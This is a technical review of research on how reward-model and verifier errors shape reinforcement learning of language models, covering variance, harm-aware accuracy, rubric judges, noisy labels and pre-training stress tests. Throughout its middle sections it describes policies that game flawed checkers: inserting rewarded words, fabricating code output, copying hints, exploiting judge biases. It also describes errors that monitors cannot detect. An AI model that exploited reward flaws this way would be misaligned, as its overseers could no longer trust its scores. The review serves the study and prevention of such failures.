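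Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to both the true reward and the proxy. Nearly equal scores make each update tiny, and the proof shows that the updates cannot quickly grow larger. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, training can provably be much faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly than with a perfectly accurate one. It is enough for the inaccurate model to score one good output much higher than all the others.

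To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on six reward models, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. They trained five of the six on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and other models' outputs, and made the sixth by compressing the differences between the true rewards without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale, then trained the policy with RLOO, which resembles GRPO but does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

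The compressed reward had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The other five ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own outputs correctly, but they had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and raised the true reward much faster. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, measured on both kinds of output. The negative correlation depends on including the compressed reward, which was built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain.

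At first, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, the learned models lost their advantage, as the true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell. Variance mostly affected how fast the true reward improved, and accuracy mostly affected how much it could improve.

The five learned reward models also help explain Wen and colleagues' result with on-policy test sets. The reward model trained only on other models' outputs ranked 76% of such outputs correctly but only 59% of the policy's. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The choice of test outputs matters a lot when reward models are accurate on different kinds of outputs.

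High variance doesn't guarantee the largest true gain either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest proxy gain, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest true gain. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which should cancel a uniform compression of the scores. This can't recover differences that are missing from the scores, and it magnifies noise when the real differences within a group are small.

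### Diversity times ranking skill

Reward variance and accuracy fit into a simple formula. Suppose an update multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For a small update, the rise in average true quality is proportional to:

(standard deviation of true quality) × (correlation between score and true quality)

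The standard deviation measures how much the policy's outputs for a prompt differ in quality, and the correlation measures how well the critic ranks them. If the update uses raw scores, the formula also includes the standard deviation of the scores, which was very small for the compressed reward.

For best-of-n selection with normally distributed quality and error, the gain is the same product multiplied by a factor that depends only on n.

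Held-out accuracy is evidence only of how well a reward model ranks answers. The result of training also depends on how much the policy's answers to a prompt differ in quality. If they are all equally good, no reward model can improve on them by selecting among them. Both the reward model's ranking accuracy and the spread in answer quality depend on the policy, so they change as it trains.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's short fiction improves when the model selects the best of its own stories. Two open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote N stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the one that won most often. A much stronger judge then compared the chosen stories with unselected stories from the same model. The chosen stories won more than half the time even at N = 2, and their advantage grew with N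 and was greater for the larger model. A critic can therefore be useful without being a better model than the policy.

The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. With a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. Variety also tends to shrink during training. Under a fixed rubric with absolute scores, the entropy of the policy's outputs, a rough measure of variety, fell to 73% of its starting value. It stayed at 93% when the judge compared pairs of stories and the researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps. Three professional annotators preferred this policy's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time.

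The format of the judgement made a large difference. With criteria added gradually in both cases, the trained policy's win rate against the starting model on an automated benchmark was 73.9% when the judge compared pairs and 55.7% when it gave absolute scores. This is another reason to test a judge in the format that training will use.

### Errors that do no harm

Ranking accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some have no effect and others speed up learning. In their simplest model, each output has a number called a logit, which determines its probability, and training changes the logit at this rate:

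rate of change = probability × advantage

Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The excellent answer's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, while the mediocre answer's grows at 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37. The policy therefore shifts quickly towards the mediocre answer. Once it writes almost nothing else, nearly every answer it samples has an advantage close to zero, and learning stalls.

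If the critic wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average score becomes −0.98, only the excellent answer has a positive advantage, and the policy moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this mistake can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the excellent answer is rare enough.

They sort errors by their effect on the growth of true reward:

| Effect | Error | Reason |
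|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad output scores higher than the best one | The policy learns to produce the bad output |
| Harmful | A common bad output scores above the policy's average but below the best output | The policy may stall on it |
| Benign | An output's score is wrong but still below the policy's average | The output usually doesn't become more likely |
| Benign | The policy almost never writes the output | It barely affects the updates |
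| Beneficial | A common mediocre output gets a low score | The policy doesn't stall on it |

A reward model causes harm if it wrongly scores the best available output below average, because the policy then learns to avoid that output.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust ranking accuracy. Each test item has one preferred output and one or more worse ones. Ordinary accuracy counts an item as correct if the preferred output has the highest score. *Harm-aware accuracy* counts it as correct if:

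highest score of a worse output < max(score of the preferred output, average score of the policy's own outputs)

If a reward model scores the preferred output 0.2 and the worse one 0.4, ordinary accuracy counts an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't if the policy's outputs average 0.5, because training shouldn't make a below-average output more common. Computing harm-aware accuracy requires samples from the policy, and the result for the same reward model can differ between policies.

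To test whether harm-aware accuracy predicts the result of training better than ordinary accuracy, the researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. A separate reward model served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the true gain, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the possible gain. The trends were similar when the researchers changed the simulated true reward or had a GPT model judge the policies. But all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative.

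With 13 reward models, a correlation below about 0.55 could plausibly be due to chance, so the advantage of harm-aware accuracy is also uncertain. A critic could also get 100% on this measure by scoring all the labelled outputs below the policy's average, in any order, so developers who use it should report ordinary accuracy as well.

Some separate evidence supports the idea that middling rewards can cause stalling. Shang and colleagues trained a model on prompts with two constraints, giving it either half a point for each constraint it met or one point only if it met both. When the starting model met one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit, but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

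### Rubric judges and answer checkers

Plesner and colleagues ran the largest test with rubric judges, using about 11,300 GPU-hours. They trained policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, and the largest on legal and financial rubrics too, with a choice of 12 judges. The three stronger judges that supplied the reference labels also graded the trained policies. These are some of the results on the hard medical questions:

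| Training judge | Agreement with reference judges | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The weakest judge, LFM2, produced poor policies. The smallest policy collapsed, and its answers shrank to about one token. But Qwen3 8B did worse than LFM2 with the largest policy, even though it agreed with the reference judges on 77% of criteria. Plesner and colleagues have not found the cause. Qwen3 8B failed to answer about 8% of the criteria in their screening, which may have contributed.

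Across all 12 judges, the correlation between agreement and the largest policy's score on these questions is 0.35. It rises to 0.86 without Qwen3 8B, then falls to 0.67 if we also leave out LFM2. For the same ten judges on a mixture of hard and ordinary questions, it is 0.36. So agreement has some value in ranking the better judges, but the correlation depends heavily on which judges and questions we include.

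A regression by Plesner and colleagues shows the same sensitivity. Across all their policies and tasks, with Qwen3 8B excluded as a judge, accuracy explains about 65% of the variation associated with the choice of judge. For the largest policy, with Qwen3 8B included, the best measure of agreement explains about 10%.

On the financial rubrics, six judges that agreed with the reference on 81–91% of criteria produced policies that scored 0.45 or 0.46. GPT oss 120B agreed on 90% but produced a policy that scored 0.38. By the end of that run, 96% of the policy's answers hit the length limit, so the training setup may have contributed to the low score.

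Gemma 4 26B, a cheap judge, produced on average 95% of the improvement that the best judge in each setting did. Plesner and colleagues chose it after seeing the results, so this doesn't show that developers could have identified it in advance. Always picking the judge whose scores had the highest rank correlation with the reference produced 85%, and always picking the cheapest produced 82%.

These comparisons have no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences between policies may be noise. The reference judges may also share biases with the training judges, which would affect both the agreement figures and the final grades.

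*VerifyBench* (Yan et al., 2026) found a clearer division among judges that compare an answer with a reference. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less harmed the policy, those with 92% or more helped it, and those in between could do either.

A large advantage in accuracy can make little difference to training. *xVerify* (2025) describes a trained answer checker that was far more accurate than its rivals but added only 0.8 points when used as a source of reward. The benefit may have been small because the rivals' errors were mostly rejections of correct answers. In that case, a more accurate checker would strengthen the training signal but remove few false rewards.

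### Low error does not guarantee low regret

A reward model can have very low error on the test data and still lead to a terrible policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen at any fixed level of error above zero. The paper defines error as the average absolute difference between learned and true reward over the data, divided by the range of the true reward. It measures how bad the policy is by its regret, which is the true reward lost by following the policy that is best according to the learned reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies.

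The theorem's main condition is that some high-regret policy exists and everything it does makes up less than a fraction ε of the data. If so, that policy is optimal for some reward function with an error of at most ε.

Suppose that, for a single prompt, 0.9% of the labelled outputs are worthless answers in an unusual style, with a true reward of 0, while the best answers have a true reward of 1. A reward model scores everything else exactly right but gives these worthless answers slightly more than 1. Its average error is about 0.9% of the reward range and it ranks at least 98% of random pairs correctly, but the policy that maximises its score produces only worthless answers.

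A low enough error does guarantee low regret if the data include every possible action in every state with some probability. But how low the error must be depends on the rarest action, and a language model has so many possible outputs that no realistic test could reach that level. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises drift from the starting policy.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a bad reward model can pass the test, but their theorem doesn't establish how often real ones do or whether training would find the bad policy. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on outputs the starting policy rarely writes have little effect over a limited period of training. The two results are compatible because Fluri and colleagues consider a policy that has fully optimised the learned reward. For the bound by Shang and colleagues to keep the effect small, the outputs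 must be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

### Accuracy as a filter

Accuracy tests can be useful for rejecting bad critics even if they don't rank good ones. The evidence mostly supports this. The benchmark by Malik and colleagues gave a rough signal among the weaker reward models, and the least accurate judges in the studies by Plesner and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues did badly. Because testing takes few resources, it is worthwhile even if it rejects only the worst critics.

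No single accuracy cut-off works everywhere. Judges with 81% accuracy harmed the policy in the study by Yan and colleagues, while a rubric judge with 65% accuracy raised the largest policy's score from 0.16 to 0.29 in the study by Plesner and colleagues. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because judging against reference answers is a different task from judging against rubric criteria. Even within one task, the cut-off may depend on the policy. LFM2, for example, raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score on hard questions but ruined the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Developers need to set the cut-off from previous training runs on similar tasks and policies, if they have any.

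Some bad critics, such as Qwen3 8B, also pass a filter based on held-out accuracy. Developers can catch some of these with quick checks on the policy's own outputs, such as how often the critic fails to answer, how much its scores vary within a prompt, and whether it can rank outputs that are already good. If two critics pass these checks, a difference of a few points in accuracy is a weak reason to choose one over the other.

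## Which errors a policy learns to use

A critic's accuracy predicts the result of training only loosely, partly because a policy can learn to exploit some errors and not others. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that add known errors to a critic, or fix existing ones, while keeping the rest of the training the same.

### Random errors

As Cai and colleagues show, a verifier with random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is correct, gives each answer an average score of:

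average score = FPR + J × true reward

The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and J is TPR − FPR, as before. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which is FPR + J × (share correct). The FPR cancels, leaving:

average score − group mean = J × (true reward − share correct)

This is the signal from a perfect verifier multiplied by J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ, so the average advantage of correct answers is J/σ higher than that of wrong ones. For a verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, this gap is 1.6 when half the answers are correct, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. When 10% are correct, the gap is 2.1, compared with 3.3, so the same error rates remove a larger share of the signal on hard prompts.

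Developers who know the error rates can't repair the signal just by rescaling the scores. If they replace each score with (score − FPR)/J, GRPO's subtraction and division leave every advantage unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore use their corrected values directly in the update.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used the gap to work out how the share of wrong answers to a prompt, w, changes during training:

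rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

The constant η is the learning rate. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, and halving J roughly doubles the number of steps this takes. If J is zero, the policy changes only by chance. If J is negative, the share of wrong answers grows until almost every answer is wrong.

To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit-test results. They ran each setting five times, without a KL penalty.

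| J | FPR | False-negative rate | Problems solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts, and a verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed the policy's ability. The other prediction, that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, is still untested because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones still had lower accuracy. That prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the policy settles at a balance between increasing reward and staying close to the starting policy, and a lower J results in a worse final policy however long training lasts.

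Rad and colleagues conclude from the two runs at J = 0.3 that false positives do more damage than false negatives. Their own formula suggests that this depends on the stage of training. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, σ is much smaller for the verifier whose only errors are false negatives, so the policy should learn more than twice as fast with it as with the verifier whose only errors are false positives. With the groups of eight used here, it should learn only about a quarter faster, because about three-quarters of the groups would contain no accepted answer. When nearly all answers are correct, the policy should instead learn faster with false positives than with false negatives. The experiment therefore supports avoiding false positives when the policy is still weak, but not as a general rule.

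### How much noise a policy tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for all answers to some questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 75.85% without noise and 4.82% before training. Only wrong answers to the flipped questions were rewarded, so J was −1 on those questions and 1 on the others, averaging 0.2. The policy must have applied what it learned from the correctly rewarded questions to the rest. With rewards flipped on half the questions, it failed to learn, as expected when the average J is zero.

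But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the questions flipped, even though the average J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, while Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse at 50% and above. Llama's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same at every level of corruption, because the policy fitted the wrong answers about as fast as the right ones. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links tolerance of noise to how well the model already handles that kind of task. J is therefore a useful guide to the direction of learning, but developers can't use it to predict how much noise a particular policy will tolerate.

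### Errors tied to a feature of the output

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compared random errors with systematic ones, such as accepting any output that contains a certain word, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can check these exactly, the researchers could follow the true reward throughout training. They trained two models with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, then tested them on 500 new problems:

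| Error added to the verifier | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
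| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3 ended well short of its clean result when the verifier rejected half its correct answers. With "Certainly", accuracy plateaued. The policy usually opened with the word and then worked through the sum properly, but once every output contained it, every output scored 1 and the policy had nothing left to learn from. With "python", accuracy collapsed as the policy wrote code it could not run and then made up the result. The same pattern appeared with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

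The word itself did little harm in either case, but the behaviour that came with it mattered. To measure this, the researchers defined the *conditional advantage* of a feature as the average advantage, calculated from the true reward, of the outputs that contain it. It is positive if those outputs are correct more often than the others. The name is a little misleading, because the quantity does not measure how much extra reward the faulty verifier gives.

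They then chose three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the untrained model's outputs and trained a separate policy for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted anything containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the main outcomes:

| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
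| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that appeared with correct answers spread whether they were common or rare, and led to a plateau. Among phrases that appeared with wrong answers, the common ones led to collapse and the rarer ones disappeared. The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy that used it eventually repeated the prompt instead of answering.

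"Let me verify" probably disappeared because correct answers were more common to begin with, so training reinforced them sooner. Once almost every answer was correct, the phrase no longer added any reward.

Gupta and Joshi summarise these results as a loss of accuracy that follows conditional advantage multiplied by starting frequency, but the four examples don't fit that. The product is −0.008 for "let me verify" and −0.017 for "reason step by", yet one policy did almost as well as with a clean verifier and the other failed completely. Starting frequency and conditional advantage are both informative, but developers should look at them separately.

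The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other models had no effect on it. Some features are too hard for a policy to produce reliably. When the verifier accepted any output whose length fell within a set range, its false-positive rate usually stayed below 0.3.

A policy learns to exploit an error more easily when the verifier makes it consistently. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all. Wrong answers containing it scored 0.5 on average at that rate, while correct answers always scored 1.

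Policies can learn to avoid systematic false negatives. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to repeat certain English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't avoid these rejections and learns nothing in that subject.

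Using an exact checker at some steps can limit the damage. Using it at one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, though improvement was still delayed. Preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the policy kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### When rubric policies find a planted bias

Wang and colleagues found a similar link between features and good answers in their experiment with biased rubric judges. The policy exploited the added bonus in six of eight settings. They marked the start of exploitation as the step when both the gap between the rewarded and ordinary scores and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature had passed their thresholds. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

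In the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they also measured an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of the feature in successful outputs) / (odds of the feature in the others)

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature appears more often in good answers. On instruction-following prompts, the policy began exploiting a bias towards particular words at step 116 (odds ratio 1.09), one towards a format at step 301 (0.86), and one towards self-praise at step 478 (0.53). On medical prompts, exploitation began at steps 68 (1.02), 91 (0.91) and 460 (0.57). The rank correlation between odds ratio and starting step is −0.83, though six runs are too few for a precise estimate.

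As ordinary training makes good answers more common, the policy also samples any feature that goes with them more often, and so receives the bonus for that feature more often. Self-praise did not go with good answers, so it had to spread without this effect. A short run can therefore end before the policy finds a bias that would have ruined a longer run.

Once a policy finds a bias, it seems to exploit it faster if the rewarded feature is easy to produce. In almost every run except those with the format bias, the share of outputs with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in 95–100%.

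### Near-perfect acceptance, almost no correct answers

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes an especially severe failure. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended in the correct two digits but was otherwise wrong, so copying it earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on example answers, of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but passed the verifier, and 40% failed it.

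After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The verifier gives correct answers and accepted errors the same score, so the reward doesn't favour either. The paper shows that two other things determine which becomes more common. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so training reinforces them more when they are more common. The same parameters also produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes correct answers more likely can make accepted errors more or less likely.

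In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When the share was 10%, correctness improved throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The language model started with an even split between correct answers and accepted errors, and its prompts offered an easy way to cheat. Its result therefore shows how badly training can go wrong, but not how often it does in practice.

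The paper also proves that a monitor with access only to the training record can't detect such errors in general, because the prompts, outputs, verdicts and updates would be identical if the accepted answers were all correct. Correctness labels from outside the verifier can help a lot. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the errors they found to adjust the updates, the policy reached 95.2% correctness.

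### Errors the policy does not amplify

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang studied errors that occur naturally in a set of unit tests, and preregistered the main analysis. Two sets of runs used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, 250 short Python tasks, five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO. In one set, the reward came from the tasks' original tests, about three per task. In the other, it came from about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang scored both sets on held-out problems with the larger kind of test suite.

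The original tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the accuracy loss was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

The share of false acceptances was already at its long-run level in the first few steps, and the untrained model wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In terms of the three-part split, the policy did not raise the false-positive rate. The weak tests raised scores throughout training, including at the start, so they inflated the reported score much more than its improvement.

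Training didn't reinforce the wrong programs, even though they earned the same reward as correct ones, probably because they had little in common. In the largest category of false acceptances, all 55 wrong programs were different. A policy that writes "Certainly" gets the reward on every prompt, but repeating a particular mistake from one function doesn't help it earn the reward on the next. The tests also still accepted correct programs, so the policy could learn to write them.

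A small audit before training indicated which tasks would give the most false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards each task gave during training. The audit did not predict any harm from these errors, but there was hardly any.

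Two other models showed the same link between the audit and the false rewards. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. A stronger policy, or one trained for longer, might learn a trick that works across many weak test suites.

### The dispute over noisy rewards

Two conclusions from 2026 appear to contradict each other, but they concern different errors. Plesner and co-workers, in a separate study from their work on rubric judges, found that an imperfect verifier is good enough. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the opposite.

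Plesner and co-workers mainly flipped unit-test rewards at random, drawing new flips on each pass through the data. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual outputs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that flipping a whole group of wrong answers still leaves them with equal scores, so it has no effect on the policy. If each answer in a group of eight wrong answers instead has a 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets a false reward. When only one does, its advantage is 2.65.

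The same study also tested real models as verifiers, with less encouraging results. The best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. "Good enough" fairly describes the small random flips, but not every imperfect verifier in the study.

Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answer keys in a set of mathematics problems were correct or unreliable as examples of wrong answers. Each key had been copied from one of the model's own supposed mistakes. Earlier researchers had trained on this set with little loss and concluded that wrong keys hardly matter. After removing the 16.4%, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 and 8.5–10.0% lower on two sets of competition problems than with training on correct keys. The policy did no better than one rewarded just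 for putting its answer in a box.

A wrong key produces both kinds of error, because it rewards one wrong answer and rejects the right one. The same errors recur whenever the problem comes up, so they don't average out. When the wrong key matches a mistake the model often makes, the reward is easy to get. The average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, so a developer watching only the reward would have preferred the worse run.

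Part of the disagreement is about the number of errors. Zhu and Kang found an average loss of 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong, close to the small losses from random flips, and 9.8 points with all the keys wrong. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so this comparison is rough, but neither suggests that a few errors are catastrophic. Zhu and Kang still found no harmless level of noise. With half the keys wrong, none of five improved training algorithms consistently recovered the loss.

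In their second experiment, they checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected human errors in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7–12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This is stronger evidence for checking real answer keys than the artificial experiment provides, because nobody designed these errors to match the model's own.

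The type of error doesn't fully explain the harm. Zhu and Kang also replaced the keys with random whole numbers, which match the model's usual mistakes much less often. Accuracy still fell 6.7–27.8% below that of the untrained model, although the random keys should have done less harm if matching those mistakes were the main cause. The policy may have learned to guess, since the only accepted answer in a group of 16 would have an advantage of nearly 3.9, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

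It is also unclear how far these results apply to models other than Qwen. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards, which is unusual, and the Llama results above suggest that other models can fail at noise levels that Qwen tolerates. Nobody has compared random flips, wrong keys and exploitable features at the same error rate across several model families, so developers have no general threshold below which they can safely ignore a verifier's errors.

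## Stress tests before training

A labelled test set measures how often a reward model errs on the outputs a policy produces now. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, so developers also need to search for bad outputs with high scores. The easiest tests to run need only some edited answers, and the most demanding is a short training run.

### Editing answers in pairs

Researchers can test a reward model by making two separate edits to an answer of known quality. The first changes only the style, for example by rewording or padding the answer. The second damages the content but keeps the style, for example by changing a number. A good reward model's score should hardly change after the first edit and should fall sharply after the second.

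It helps to combine the edits, because the scores then show how much the critic values style relative to correctness. Suppose a critic gives these scores to four versions of an answer:

| | Plain style | Favoured style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The critic ranks the correct answer higher when both answers have the same style. But the favoured style adds 0.20 to the score and correctness adds only 0.15, so a wrong answer in the favoured style outscores a correct answer in the plain style.

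*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) used this design on 100 correct answers per task from a policy in training. A fixed rule made the wrong versions by changing one small component, such as a number or an operator in a program, and an exact checker confirmed that each one was wrong. The style edit added a harmless line at the start. The critic scored the correct version higher in 91.5–100% of comparisons, and in every task correctness affected the score more than the added line did. The study tried only one such line, so the critic may still overrate other styles.

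Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, made thousands of edited pairs to test two process reward models for mathematics, Skywork and Qwen. Rewording or padding a solution usually changed the scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Edits that damaged the content had mixed effects. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question typically lowered Skywork's score by about 0.8 but hardly changed Qwen's. Inserting false assumptions into the reasoning lowered Qwen's score by the full point for some solutions but hardly changed it for many others. Policies later learned to exploit both models, even though both had passed the tests with style edits.

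The edits need checking, since a rewording can accidentally make a correct answer wrong. *DynaCF* (2026) checks them with automatic rules. It discards edits that are empty or change nothing, requires the two versions to share at least 55% of their tokens (75% for code), and requires edits to mathematics and code to keep every number. An edit that only deletes the word "not" would pass these rules, so somebody should also read a sample of the pairs.

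Some evidence suggests that robustness to such edits improves training. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models made robust to transformed inputs led to better outputs than an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons, which is a modest advantage.

### Fuzzing a checker

In software testing, *fuzzing* means automated testing with malformed or unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies this method to checkers of mathematics answers, tool calls and code. A program generates near-miss outputs by category, such as answers that contradict themselves, tool calls with a wrong value, and programs that work only on the visible tests. A lenient and a strict version of the checker grade each output. Developers then inspect the cases that the lenient version accepts and the strict one rejects, add a check, and repeat the test with new variations.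 The whole process ran in ordinary Python without a GPU.

The researcher put the bugs in the lenient versions on purpose, so their error rates aren't estimates for real checkers. The method is most useful for finding which fix matters. Among 100 wrong programs, the lenient checker accepted 55. Ignoring printed text and checking only returned values reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

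The study also tested existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics answers. In all ten, the right value appeared somewhere in the text but was not marked as the final answer, so whether these count as errors depends on the format the task requires. A stricter checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct answers. But it failed to parse 24 of the 100 outputs, compared with 10 for Math-Verify, so it might reject correct answers in formats that the test didn't include. A validator for tool calls rejected all 80 bad calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so the result doesn't show how well it checks calls it can parse.

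The researcher tested the effect of optimising against a checker with such errors by letting a simple learning algorithm choose among fixed answer templates. When the lenient mathematics checker supplied the reward, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 17% of the answers. When the strict checker supplied the reward, the average reward was 0.91 and the checker accepted 91% of the answers. The experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show whether a real policy would write these answers often enough to learn them.

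### Selecting the critic's favourites

Best-of-N selection applies optimisation pressure without changing the policy. Developers sample 64 outputs per prompt from the starting policy and select the highest-scoring output among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. Labellers then rate the selected outputs without seeing the reward model's scores, and developers plot the rated quality against N. With 200 prompts, this takes at most 800 labels. If quality is still rising at the largest N, the reward model's highest scores are still informative. If quality falls, the outputs selected at that point are examples of outputs that the reward model overrates.

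The test concentrates on the top of the score range. At N = 64, the chosen output is in the top 1% of scores about 47% of the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that quality can fall as N grows only if outputs with higher scores are worse on average somewhere in the ranking. They also show that if every output in a pool has a label, as with an exact checker, that pool alone is enough to compute the quality curve for every N up to the pool's size.

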